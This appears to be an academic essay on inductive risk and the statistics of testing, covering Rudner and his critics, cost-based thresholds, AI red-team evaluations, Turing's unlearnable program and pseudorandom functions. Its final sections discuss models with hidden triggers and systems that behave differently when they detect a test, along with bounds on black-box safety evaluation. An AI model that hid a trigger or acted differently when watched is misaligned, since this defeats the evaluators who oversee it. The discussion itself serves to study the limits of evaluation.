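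A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may protect the public too little. Counting them all as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these consequences have to weigh them when they decide how to classify doubtful slides.

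The usual safeguard is to hide from the pathologists which rats received the chemical. One who tends to see too many tumours should then see too many in both groups, and the difference between the groups should stay about the same. But the two higher doses of dioxin visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides. Most of the borderline growths were also in those groups, so the errors would not have cancelled out.

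The number of rats raises a similar problem. If the lowest dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, a study of 50 rats would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of showing no extra cases. A scientist who detected no effect and concluded that the dose was safe would take a considerable risk. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

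Anyone who tests a system for sensible conversation faces the pathologists' difficulty. Suppose 295 of 300 replies are clearly sensible and five are odd. If the tester lets the odd ones pass, the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If she counts them as failures, it is about 3.5 per cent. She can't use the formula to decide which count is right.

Douglas recognises limits to the argument. Wanting a claim to be true gives a scientist no reason to think it is. Some research, such as work on the properties of atom beams, has no foreseeable consequences outside its own field. And if the chance of error is extremely small, scientists can ignore it, as we all ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting us. But whether a chance is small enough to ignore also depends on how serious the error would be. A one-in-a-million chance may be negligible for a belt buckle but not for a nuclear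 reactor.

### Replies to Rudner

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities, and people who need to act can combine these with their own view of the consequences. He pointed out that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, so how serious it is to be wrong about it depends on the decision. A failure rate below 1 per cent may be good enough for a box in a toy but not for the same box in a medical pump. Calling a system "safe" without saying what it is safe for raises a similar problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people have used safely. Even if this is good evidence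 for the old uses, errors may do much more harm in a new one.

Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists only state probabilities. He answered that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p thereby accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and so still needs a value judgement. His answer is not decisive as it stands, because someone can be 70 per cent confident that it will rain without accepting any claim about their own confidence. And if assigning a probability always required accepting a further hypothesis, the series would never end.

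Rudner's answer is stronger when someone publishes a probability for others to use. A tester who reports a 99.7 per cent chance that the next reply will be right has accepted that there were 300 clean tests and that a uniform prior is suitable. With other priors, the same record gave probabilities from 50 to 99.999 per cent. In the dioxin case, the pathologists had to decide what counted as a tumour before anyone could calculate a probability.

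The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought that the people who apply a scientific result should weigh the consequences. Douglas objects that those people never see many of the choices behind the result, and that they tend to take a scientist's word as authoritative. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society is a reason for individual scientists not to consider social consequences. This argument has some merit, because a tester who guesses how much a failure would harm a hospital may guess badly, and the hospital would not know that her guess had affected the result. She can avoid part of the problem by reporting the five odd replies separately and letting the hospital decide how to count them.

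In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. A homeowner may believe that her house will not burn down and still buy insurance. Levi thought that someone seeking the truth has to balance the risk of error against the value of an informative answer, but can do so by the standards of inquiry, without considering practical consequences.

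The distinction is valid, and testers need it. An engineer who believes that a box is sound can reasonably refuse to connect it to a reactor without changing her mind about the box. But a tester's client usually wants a verdict to act on, and even a purely theoretical claim can lead people to act.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, show how this happens in machine learning. They agree with Levi that interpreting a score and using it to make a decision are separate steps, and that a good interpretation does not by itself justify the use. In one of their cases, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes in the lives of young people from survey data on 4,242 families, and all of them predicted poorly. The conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable would be a claim about the world, not a decision, but if it is wrong, governments may give up on useful policies.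 If people wrongly conclude instead that life outcomes are highly predictable, governments may waste money on algorithms that don't work. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore hold that the amount of evidence we require must depend on the consequences of interpreting a score as well as those of using it.

Their own conclusion about the competition is only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor overall. Gregor Betz recommended this kind of caution in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their claims until those claims are beyond reasonable doubt. The tester can say that the box replied correctly to 300 numbers, and that if she drew them independently and at random, a box with a failure rate above 1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. She can say this without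 claiming that the box is sound or knowing what it is for.

Of the three replies to Rudner, Betz's is the most useful to a tester, because she only has to write a longer sentence. But she can't list every assumption she has made, and if she hedges too much, she will tell the client nothing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's own argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the format in which they have to communicate their results. If a report form has only two boxes, "pass" and "fail", a careful tester still has to tick one. However well she hedges, someone eventually has to decide whether to use the system.

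### Setting a threshold from the costs

That decision can sometimes be put in numbers. Suppose that a failure would cost C, and that refusing to use the box would cost B, the benefit its owner would miss. If the failure rate is p, one use has an expected cost of p × C. Using the box once is therefore worthwhile if

> p × C < B, which means p < B/C

The tester doesn't know p, but the 3/n rule gives her an upper limit on it. For this limit to be lower than B/C, she needs

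> n > 3C/B

| Cost of a failure ÷ cost of refusing | Failure rate must be below | Clean tests | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 69 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 190 years |

Rudner's belt buckle example belongs near the top of this table, and his drug example much further down. The calculation supports his view that the evidence we need depends on how serious a mistake would be, at least when we have to act. Levi could still say that what we should believe is a separate question.

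The calculation assumes a 95 per cent level, which does not follow from B or C. Anyone willing to use a prior can avoid this assumption by comparing B/C directly with the probability that the next reply will be wrong. After n clean tests, this probability is 1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior, and 1/(n + 2)^2 with the prior that puts half its probability on "never fails".

| Method | Clean tests if the ratio is 1,000 | Clean tests if the ratio is a million |
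|---|---|---|
| 3/n rule | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Uniform prior | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| Half on "never fails" | 30 | about 1,000 |

A tester who relies on the last row of the table risks a loss a million times as large as the benefit on the strength of her initial opinion of the box. The worse a failure would be, the more carefully she should examine her reasons for that opinion.

The formula also applies to a single use. If every use brings its own benefit B, the threshold stays the same however often the owner uses the box. But if the owner gets B only once, for letting the box run a thousand times, the chance of at least one failure is about 1,000p, so the tester needs a thousand times as many clean tests.

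C stands for the average loss from a failure, which can be misleading if some failures are far worse than others. A box that usually fails by returning a blank page, but very rarely triggers an explosion, may pass every feasible test and still be too dangerous to use. Adding up losses and benefits also hides who bears the losses and who gets the benefits. The owner may receive B while strangers bear C, and whether that is acceptable is the kind of ethical question Rudner had in mind.

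B is easy to underestimate, because whatever people use instead of the box may fail too. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which uses automated inspection of weld X-rays as its example, recommends considering the risk of existing practice as well as the benefits of a new model. Suppose the harm from a failure is 1,000 times the benefit of using the box, and the clerk now doing the work makes an equally harmful mistake once in 500 cases. Replacing the clerk is worthwhile if the box's failure rate is below 1/1,000 + 1/500, or 0.3 per cent. The tester then needs only 1,000 clean tests instead of 3,000.

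The calculation also depends on the assumptions of the 3/n rule and on the tests coming from the same distribution as the cases in which people will use the box.

### Costs in the evaluation of AI models

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company's research laboratory, brings the cost of error into tests of AI models in a different way. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. A clean test is slightly more likely if the lower rate is true, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

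> (1 − p) / (1 − p/2)

Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should release the model once the odds in favour of the higher rate are no more than 1 to L. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first and L is 100, the clean tests have to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. The table compares the number of tests this takes with the number required by the exact form of the 3/n rule.

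| Higher harm rate (p) | Clean tests for 95% confidence that the rate is below p | Clean tests if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row.

Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests in the first row, to about 1,830. In the calculation with B and C, making a failure 100 times as bad required 100 times as many tests. The results differ because Kaur fixes the two harm rates and works out how sure the developer must be that the higher one is false, whereas the other calculation uses B and C to determine how low the rate must be. A developer needs to answer both questions. Someone has to choose which harm rate is too high before L can matter, and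 a reasonable person would choose a much lower rate for catastrophic harms than for rude replies. Moving down one row of the table multiplies the number of tests by ten.

Kaur recommends that evaluators publish L and the initial odds along with their results. Readers who disagree about how bad each error would be could then redo the calculation, which would partly achieve the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. But evaluators would still face a choice like the pathologists', because the harm rate depends on the rule for scoring outputs. For the same model, a judge who flags borderline outputs will find a higher rate than one who doesn't.

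Evaluators also have to decide what to count as one test. Many test suites contain families of similar prompts, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. If prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within each family is 0.1, Kaur's formula implies that 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. As another example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 states that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive one response at a time, so comparing the failure rate with B/C requires the rate per response, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate this from the published figures.

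## Is finding a system's laws like breaking a code or like approximate science?

To predict a box's replies to untried inputs, a tester needs to know its law of behaviour, the regularity that fixes every reply, or something close to it. Scientists usually reach a law through rough versions that each predict a little better than the last. Someone looking for the key to a good cipher can't work this way, because a key with one wrong digit is as useless as one with every digit wrong. How far a tester can get in a reasonable time depends largely on which of these searches hers resembles.

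### Turing's challenge

Turing used a program of his own to show that a law can exist even though nobody can find it. He was answering people who thought that human behaviour has no complete laws. He said no amount of observation could establish this. If we could always be sure of finding laws where they exist, he argued, we could observe any machine that jumps between distinct states for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", and learn to predict it. His Manchester program, the model for the decimal box, was a counterexample. It answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict even one reply to an untried number.

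The program had a law, since Turing wrote it. So if he was right about how hard it was to predict, failing to find a law does not show that there is none. One such machine is enough for the argument, which leaves open whether people have laws of behaviour. The evidence about the program is the argument's weak point, because Turing published neither the program nor a proof that observers could not work it out.

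Turing had already used the example at a discussion in Manchester on 27 October 1949, which Blum describes in *Michael Polanyi* as the seed of the 1950 paper. According to the discussion notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine* (by Turing and others), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi said that a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that it would be impossible to find the program inserted into "quite a simple machine", and that we are in the same position with the brain.

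Polanyi answered that empirical methods cannot settle a logical problem. He thought any specification of the mind would contain unspecified elements, however long the search went on. Turing's example refutes only the inference from "nobody has specified it" to "nobody could", so it doesn't refute Polanyi's claim. Later in the meeting someone asked for clarification of the point about the undiscoverable program, but the notes record no answer.

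### What the program may have been

*Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) suggests that the program simulated a cipher machine. Turing had broken German ciphers during the war and afterwards advised GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, also took the program to be a cipher system and noted how little storage it needed.

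Copeland and Proudfoot's main candidate is a version of Tunny, the machine that enciphered the German army's highest-level messages. Tunny turned each letter into five binary figures and added a figure from its wheels to each, with 1 + 1 = 0. The German machine had twelve wheels. Jack Good and Donald Michie, two of Turing's wartime colleagues, argued that a version with ten would have been much more secure. In that version, two wheels produce each of the five added figures, and every wheel moves one step per letter. Pins around a wheel's edge determine whether it contributes a 1 or a 0.

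This suggestion has a difficulty that Copeland and Proudfoot do not discuss. A tester knows both the input and the reply, so she can add them together and recover the figures that the wheels produced. The first figure depends on one wheel with 41 pins and another with 43. If k(t) is what these wheels produce together at step t, then

> k(t + 84) = k(t) + k(t + 41) + k(t + 43)

The equation holds because the first wheel returns to the same pin after 41 steps and the second after 43. If we add all four terms, every pin occurs twice and cancels. Similar equations with shorter spans hold for the other four figures. After 84 inputs, which take less than three minutes, a tester who knew the lengths of the wheels could predict every later reply. If she knew only that there were two wheels for each figure, she could try all of the roughly 5,000 pairs of lengths up to 100.

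Wartime codebreakers could not choose the machine's inputs, and they also had to work out its design. Turing would still probably have seen this weakness, since according to Copeland and Proudfoot he had invented a related technique, differencing, to attack Tunny. If his program was a cipher machine, it was probably harder to break than the plain ten-wheel Tunny. Copeland and Proudfoot accept that he may have modified the design in ways that nobody can now reconstruct.

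Turing's statement that the program used "1000 units of storage" is ambiguous too. Copeland and Proudfoot take a unit to be a line of 40 binary digits on one of the computer's storage tubes, which makes 40,000 bits. But *Appendix – The Pilot Machine*, in Turing's manual for programmers, gives the electronic store as four tubes of 32 lines each, or 128 lines. The rest of a 1,000-line program would have had to go on the magnetic wheel, which for most of the computer's life had no more than 15 working tracks, enough for 960 lines. This "small programme" would therefore have taken up nearly all of the machine's storage.

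The 1950 paper measures storage in binary digits, as does Turing's *The Forms of Storage Used*, which describes a later computer whose lines held 20 digits instead of 40. A unit was therefore more likely to be one binary digit. If so, the program filled only 25 lines, less than one tube. The pins of a ten-wheel Tunny would take 403 of the 1,000 bits and leave room for about thirty instructions, which would be tight.

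It is also unclear what Turing meant by a "figure". Copeland and Proudfoot illustrate the program with binary digits, but the word ordinarily means a decimal digit. It could also mean a teleprinter character, since the manual uses sixteen of these to represent the 80 binary digits of the computer's accumulator. The times below are calculated assuming two seconds per reply.

| Meaning of "sixteen-figure" | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
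|---|---|---|
| Sixteen binary digits | 65,536 | 36 hours |
| Sixteen decimal digits | 10^16 | 630 million years |
| Sixteen teleprinter characters | about 1.2 × 10^24 | about 8 × 10^16 years |

If the figures were binary and the program kept no state, anyone could have written down all its replies in a day and a half, and Turing's thousand years would make no sense. If they were decimal, a thousand years would cover only about 1.6 of every million inputs. The computer's punching speed slightly favours the binary reading. At 0.15 seconds per character, punching sixteen decimal digits would have taken 2.4 seconds, longer than the two seconds Turing gave for a reply, although he may have counted only the calculation time.

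### "Turing's Wager"

Some neuroscientists have drawn a much larger conclusion from the Manchester program. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) attributes to Turing the argument that a complete mathematical description of the brain would take well over a thousand years to find, because working out the program's calculations would take at least a thousand years and the brain's are far more complicated.

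Thwaites and colleagues recognise that investigators now have advantages that Turing's observer lacked. Measuring the electrical charges inside the computer as it ran would leave fewer possibilities to consider, and brain scanners offer a similar advantage. Computers can also test thousands of candidate equations per second. But Thwaites and colleagues think this helps less than it seems to, because the Manchester program alone may have more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. They recommend that neuroscientists continue by modelling the parts of the brain that matter for a particular illness or device, and by looking for basic principles that would rule out many candidates at once.

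Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing never made this argument. He concluded only that failing to find laws does not show that there are none. He also wrote, in about 1947, that modelling the brain interested him more than the practical uses of the computer he was designing.

They also object that the conclusion does not follow, even if the program would take a thousand years to work out and the brain is more complicated. If the program simulated a cipher machine, the machine's designer had set out to defeat analysis. A more complicated system that nobody designed for that purpose could still be easier to understand.

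The ten-wheel Tunny shows that the number of candidates is a poor measure of difficulty. Its pins have 2^403, or about 10^121, possible arrangements, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Yet 84 replies are enough to predict the rest, because the wheels combine in a simple way that lets a tester rule out enormous numbers of arrangements at once. Thwaites and colleagues' recommendation to look for basic principles is sensible for the same reason. Turing's program is therefore not evidence about how long it will take to model the brain, though the brain may still be hard to model.

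### Enough evidence, but too much searching

The replies from Turing's program may contain enough information to identify its law even if nobody can extract it. The learning bound from "The case that passed tests give graded support" gives an estimate of how many replies are needed. The estimate assumes that the program kept no state and that the tester wants 99 per cent confidence that a rule is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. The results again come from arithmetic.

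| Length of the program | Random replies | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | about 70,000 | 39 hours |
| 40,000 bits | about 2.8 million | 64 days |

After 39 hours, any 1,000-bit program that fitted all the replies would almost certainly be nearly right. But searching all 2^1,000 (about 10^301) strings of 1,000 bits would take a computer more than 10^275 years, even at a billion billion strings per second. The tester needs a shortcut, like the equation for Tunny, and modern cryptography gives strong reasons to think that none exists for some rules.

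In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's key can easily compute its outputs, but no one without the key can feasibly tell them from random ones. They started with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long. No feasible test can tell the longer string from a random string of the same length. L denotes the left half of the generator's output, and R the right half.

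1. Start with the secret key, k.
2. Write the input in binary and read it from left to right.
3. For each 0, replace the current string with the left half of what the generator makes from it. For each 1, use the right half.
4. The string at the end is the reply.

The reply to 101, for example, is R(L(R(k))). The calculations form a tree that begins with the key and branches at every binary digit. A sixteen-digit decimal number has at most 54 binary digits, so someone with the key can find any of the 10^16 replies in at most 54 steps.

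To see why an observer without the key can't tell the replies from random ones, suppose she could. Now we replace the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time from the top, until all the replies are truly random. Since she can tell the first tree from the last, she must be able to detect the replacement at one of the 54 levels, at least to some extent. But the only change at any level is that random strings replace the generator's. She would therefore have a feasible test for telling the generator's output from random strings, and we assumed there was none.

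Such an observer cannot predict untried replies either, because predicting them noticeably better than chance would distinguish them from random ones. This holds even if she knows everything about the box except the key and chooses each input based on earlier replies. This makes the result more troubling than the proof by Maguire and colleagues, which a tester could escape by narrowing the hypothesis class. With a 128-bit key, the class contains only about 3.4 × 10^38 boxes. Three sixteen-digit replies, or six seconds of testing, would almost always leave only one key that fits. But finding that key by trying a billion billion keys per second could take about ten trillion years.

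The result assumes that suitable generators exist. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby later showed that they exist exactly when one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes appears to be an example, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. Cryptographers believe one-way functions exist because decades of attempts to reverse the best candidates have failed. The theory also defines "feasible" by how the work grows as keys get longer, so it does not guarantee that any particular small program is secure, and a modern computer might well crack Turing's program quickly.

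Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant reached a related conclusion about learning from random examples in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). One of their arguments uses the RSA cipher, in which anyone can encrypt a number but only the holder of a secret key can easily decrypt it. A toy version encrypts x by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 5 becomes 26.

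Suppose someone wants to learn to tell from an enciphered number alone whether the original number was odd or even. Anyone can produce examples, such as "8, even" and "26, odd", by picking numbers and enciphering them. If a learning method could extract the rule from such examples, it would recover part of every message without the secret key. Cryptographers have shown that anyone who could reliably recover even this much could decipher whole messages. So if RSA is secure with large enough numbers, no efficient method can learn the rule.

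Kearns and Valiant showed that fairly small logical formulas and finite-state machines can represent rules of this kind. If RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn every such formula or machine from random examples, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing. L* can learn finite-state machines efficiently because it chooses the sequences it asks about and has a teacher who corrects its guesses. A tester who only watches the inputs that other people enter has neither advantage. RSA would become insecure if someone built a large enough quantum computer, although other candidates for one-way functions might survive.

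These theorems show that some compact rules are probably impossible to learn in practice, but not that the rule the tester is studying is one of them.

### Laws that are nearly right

Physicists have repeatedly made good predictions with laws that turned out to be wrong. Galileo held that a falling body's speed increases at a constant rate, now called g, so that in the absence of air it falls a distance of ½ × g × t² in t seconds. Near the ground, g is about 9.81 metres per second per second. According to Newton, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. If R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, the acceleration at height h is

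> g × (R / (R + h))²

| Height above the ground | Galileo (m/s²) | Newton (m/s²) | Error in Galileo's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.81 | 9.8097 | 0.003% |
| 10 km | 9.81 | 9.78 | 0.3% |
| 400 km | 9.81 | 8.69 | 13% |
| At the Moon's distance | 9.81 | 0.0027 | about 3,600 times too large |

For a stone dropped from 100 metres, both laws predict a fall of about 4.5 seconds, and their predictions differ by only 0.00006 seconds. Air resistance affects the time far more, but physicists can study its effect separately and add a correction. Galileo's law is a special case of Newton's because the bracket in the formula is almost exactly 1 when h is small compared with R.

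Einstein's theory of gravity changes the predicted acceleration near the ground by less than one part in a billion. The difference is easier to see in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times a century, so this is an error of about one part in twelve million. Astronomers could detect the discrepancy only because Newton's theory had already accounted for almost everything else.

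In Einstein's theory, gravity is a curvature of space and time, not a force, so Newton's account of what gravity is may not be even nearly right. But someone who only wants to know how bodies are disposed to fall needs good predictions, and Newton's were good over a huge range.

With a pseudorandom function, a tester's score doesn't improve as she gets closer to the key, so she can't use her score to work out which bit to change. Even if she has 127 of the key's 128 bits right, she will match an average of 1.6 of the sixteen decimal digits in each reply, the same as she would by guessing.

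Moore's combination locks illustrate how breaking a code differs from approximate science. An eight-digit lock that gives no sign until the whole code is right can take up to 10^8 attempts to open. If the lock is worn and clicks for each correctly placed digit, a thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 80 attempts. Scientists make progress because they can often tell when a hypothesis is partly right.

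### When codes resemble science

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), Turing wrote that physicists and cryptographers face remarkably similar problems. He compared the laws of the universe to the system of encipherment, the evidence to the intercepted messages, and the important physical constants to the key for a particular day or message.

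Constants are like keys in that the investigator starts without knowing them, but small errors in them have very different effects. A physicist who puts g at 9.7 instead of 9.81 will predict falling distances that are about 1 per cent too short, while someone who gets one digit of a modern cipher's key wrong will decrypt the message into unreadable text.

But Turing worked on older ciphers. He and his colleagues broke messages on Enigma, another German cipher machine, partly by accumulating many small pieces of evidence. For example, they might test whether two messages began with the machine in the same position. If they did, the enciphered messages would agree wherever the originals had the same letter in the same place, which in German naval messages happened at about one place in 17. If they didn't, the enciphered messages would agree by chance at about one place in 26. Each agreement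 therefore multiplied the odds of a shared position by 26/17, or about 1.53, and each disagreement multiplied them by about 0.98. Over 1,000 letters, 59 agreements and 941 disagreements would together multiply the odds by about 140.

Times Higher Education's *Neural code-breaker* compares this method to how a viewer gradually notices that some dots on a screen of randomly moving dots are drifting in the same direction. Scientists weigh evidence this way when no single experiment is decisive.

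The codebreakers could also work on one part of a key at a time. Five of Tunny's wheels had about 22 million possible combinations of starting positions. Bill Tutte found a statistical test that could pick out the right positions for two of the wheels while the others were still unknown. Those two wheels, with 41 and 31 pins, had only 1,271 combinations. Even so, according to Copeland, in *Colossus*, the British first intercepted Tunny messages in June 1941 and did not read current ones until July 1942.

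In the 1948 report, Turing also describes recovering a machine's rules by observation, which contrasts with his later challenge. A table determined what the machine did in each of its numbered situations. Turing observed its visible actions for "some thousands of moments", worked out how to tell which situation it was in, and reconstructed the table. Copeland's collection gives 1,000 as the suggested number of situations, so the table was probably at least as long as the Manchester program on the smaller reading. The machine was easier to work out because Turing had designed it and knew what form its rules took. From situation s, for example, it could move only to the remainder when 2s or 2s + 1 is divided by the number of situations.

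### When science resembles a code

Some physical systems, which scientists now call chaotic, have simple laws but are very hard to predict. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche killed a man a year later.

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather, entering one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month they no longer resembled each other. The rounding error was about one part in 4,000, so twelve doublings were enough to make it as large as the value itself.

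Chaos limits how far ahead a scientist can predict, but it does not prevent gradual progress. In Lorenz's simulation, a forecast for the next day was nearly right even when it started from slightly wrong data. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would add about thirteen days of useful prediction. Average rainfall and the usual range of temperatures may be predictable much further ahead than the weather on a particular day.

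Turing thought that machines with distinct states were free of this problem, because reasonably accurate knowledge of such a machine's state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it later. He was referring to physical errors too small to confuse one state with another, such as a slightly high voltage. A wrong digit in a cipher's key produces a different state, and its effects can spread like the errors in Lorenz's simulation. Designers often build ciphers by repeating a simple mixing step until every digit of the output depends on every digit of the key.

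The main difference is what the investigator can observe. A meteorologist can check the forecast every day and see where it starts to go wrong. The Manchester computer could carry out about 1,100 instructions in two seconds, but Turing's observer saw only the final number. If she could have read the store after every instruction, she would have seen one addition or shift at a time, and could probably have worked out the program in an afternoon. Thwaites and colleagues were therefore right that measurements inside a machine make the search easier.

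### Signs that a system permits approximation

A tester can look for these differences before she knows the law. She can enter pairs of inputs that differ in a single digit and see whether the replies are also similar. She can change one part of the input while keeping the rest fixed, then see whether the same change has the same effect when the other parts are different. She can also record anything the system produces between the input and the final reply.

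| | Falling stone | Weather | Ten-wheel Tunny | Pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do similar inputs give similar replies? | Yes | For some days | Yes, at the same step | No |
| Does a partly correct rule beat guessing? | Yes | For short forecasts | Yes | No |
| Can she study the parts separately? | Yes | To some extent | Yes | No |
| Can she observe intermediate steps? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

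The most useful check is to look for a rough rule in some of the replies and then see how well it predicts the rest. For example, she might try to predict the last digit of each remaining reply. If she guessed, she would get about 100 right out of 1,000, and very rarely more than 130. If she gets 150 right with her rule, it reflects a real regularity, however crudely, and she can look for a pattern in its mistakes, as astronomers did with Mercury.

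If the rule gets only 100 right, she has learned much less. The box may have no simple law, or it may have one that she can't see without the key. She can't tell which is true from any list of failed rules, as Turing showed with his program.

Success also has a limit, because one box can combine both kinds of rule. Suppose a programmer makes a box that adds 7 to every number, except that a pseudorandom function with a secret key selects one input in a billion for a wrong reply. The tester would discover the addition rule within minutes and could use it to predict almost every reply she checked. But unless she happened to enter one of the selected numbers, she would have no evidence that there were ten million of them, and even after finding several she could not predict the next.

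## Whether tested cases represent the untested ones

Suppose the tester draws numbers uniformly at random from all 10^16 inputs of the decimal box, but a shop then uses the box only for whole-number prices below 10,000. If the box fails on every number below 10,000 and on no others, its failure rate is one in a trillion across all inputs but 100 per cent in the shop. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the fault.

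The 3/n rule only limits the failure rate for inputs drawn the way the tester drew hers. Her result still tells the shop something if the two distributions are not too far apart. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate under test. After n clean tests, the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate in use is therefore about

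> 3w/n

With w = 10, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate in use. For the shop, w is a trillion, so the limit is far above 100 per cent and useless to the clerks. The tester has to learn w from the people who will use the box, because its replies don't show what they will enter.

For many systems, nobody knows w. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that correctly answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set.

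### Rare triggers

A trigger is a condition that makes a system misbehave. The table gives the probability that independent random tests all miss one.

| How often the trigger occurs under test | 10,000 tests all miss it | 30,000 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 1,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 case in 100,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 case in a million | 99% | 97% |
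| Never | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the chance that every test misses the trigger is 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37 for 10,000 tests and 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05 for 30,000. The owner might be able to tolerate it if the trigger were equally rare in use, but a condition that occurs in one test in 10,000 may occur in half of all real cases.

More tests of the same kind will not reveal a behaviour if its trigger never occurs in them. A program that fails from the first day of next year will pass every test this year unless the tester sets the clock forward.

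### Finks and masks

Philosophers call the device on C. B. Martin's dead wire a fink, after his 1994 paper. A fink gives an object a disposition, or takes one away, just as the stimulus arrives. The packing around the glass is a mask, and so is the antidote in Alexander Bird's 1998 discussion of poison. A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing.

A fink or mask misleads a tester most when the test itself triggers it. If a device cuts the current in a live wire whenever an electrician's meter approaches, but not when a bare hand does, the electrician will find the wire dead no matter how often she measures it.

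Suppose a shop assistant takes money from the till when he is alone, but never when the manager is watching. If her presence removes his wish to steal, it works like a fink. If he still wants the money but restrains himself, it works like a mask. Either way, she would see the same thousand honest days. On Choi and Gundersen's account, which makes the circumstances part of the condition, he is disposed to be honest when watched and to steal when alone. The manager has tested the first disposition thoroughly, but standing in the shop for longer would not test the second. A hidden camera would test it, because his behaviour depends on whether he can tell that someone is watching.

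Any system that responds to signs of a test can behave differently when it is not being tested, even if it has no wishes of its own. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

A test can also mask a disposition by accident. Barnett and Thiergart report that the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one kind in a security test. When other researchers later changed the software the model worked through, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. The model already had the ability, but the original test gave it no good way to use that ability.

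### A bound for hidden triggers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be about an AI model with a hidden trigger. For each input, the model computes a yes-or-no value that the tester can't see, and it behaves differently when the value is yes. One of his examples is a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in tests but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

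- ε is the probability that a test case contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a case in use contains it.
- L is the difference in failure rate between cases with the trigger and cases without it.
- m is the number of tests, drawn independently.

The tester sees the outputs and has to estimate the failure rate in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. He proves that for at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

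> (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

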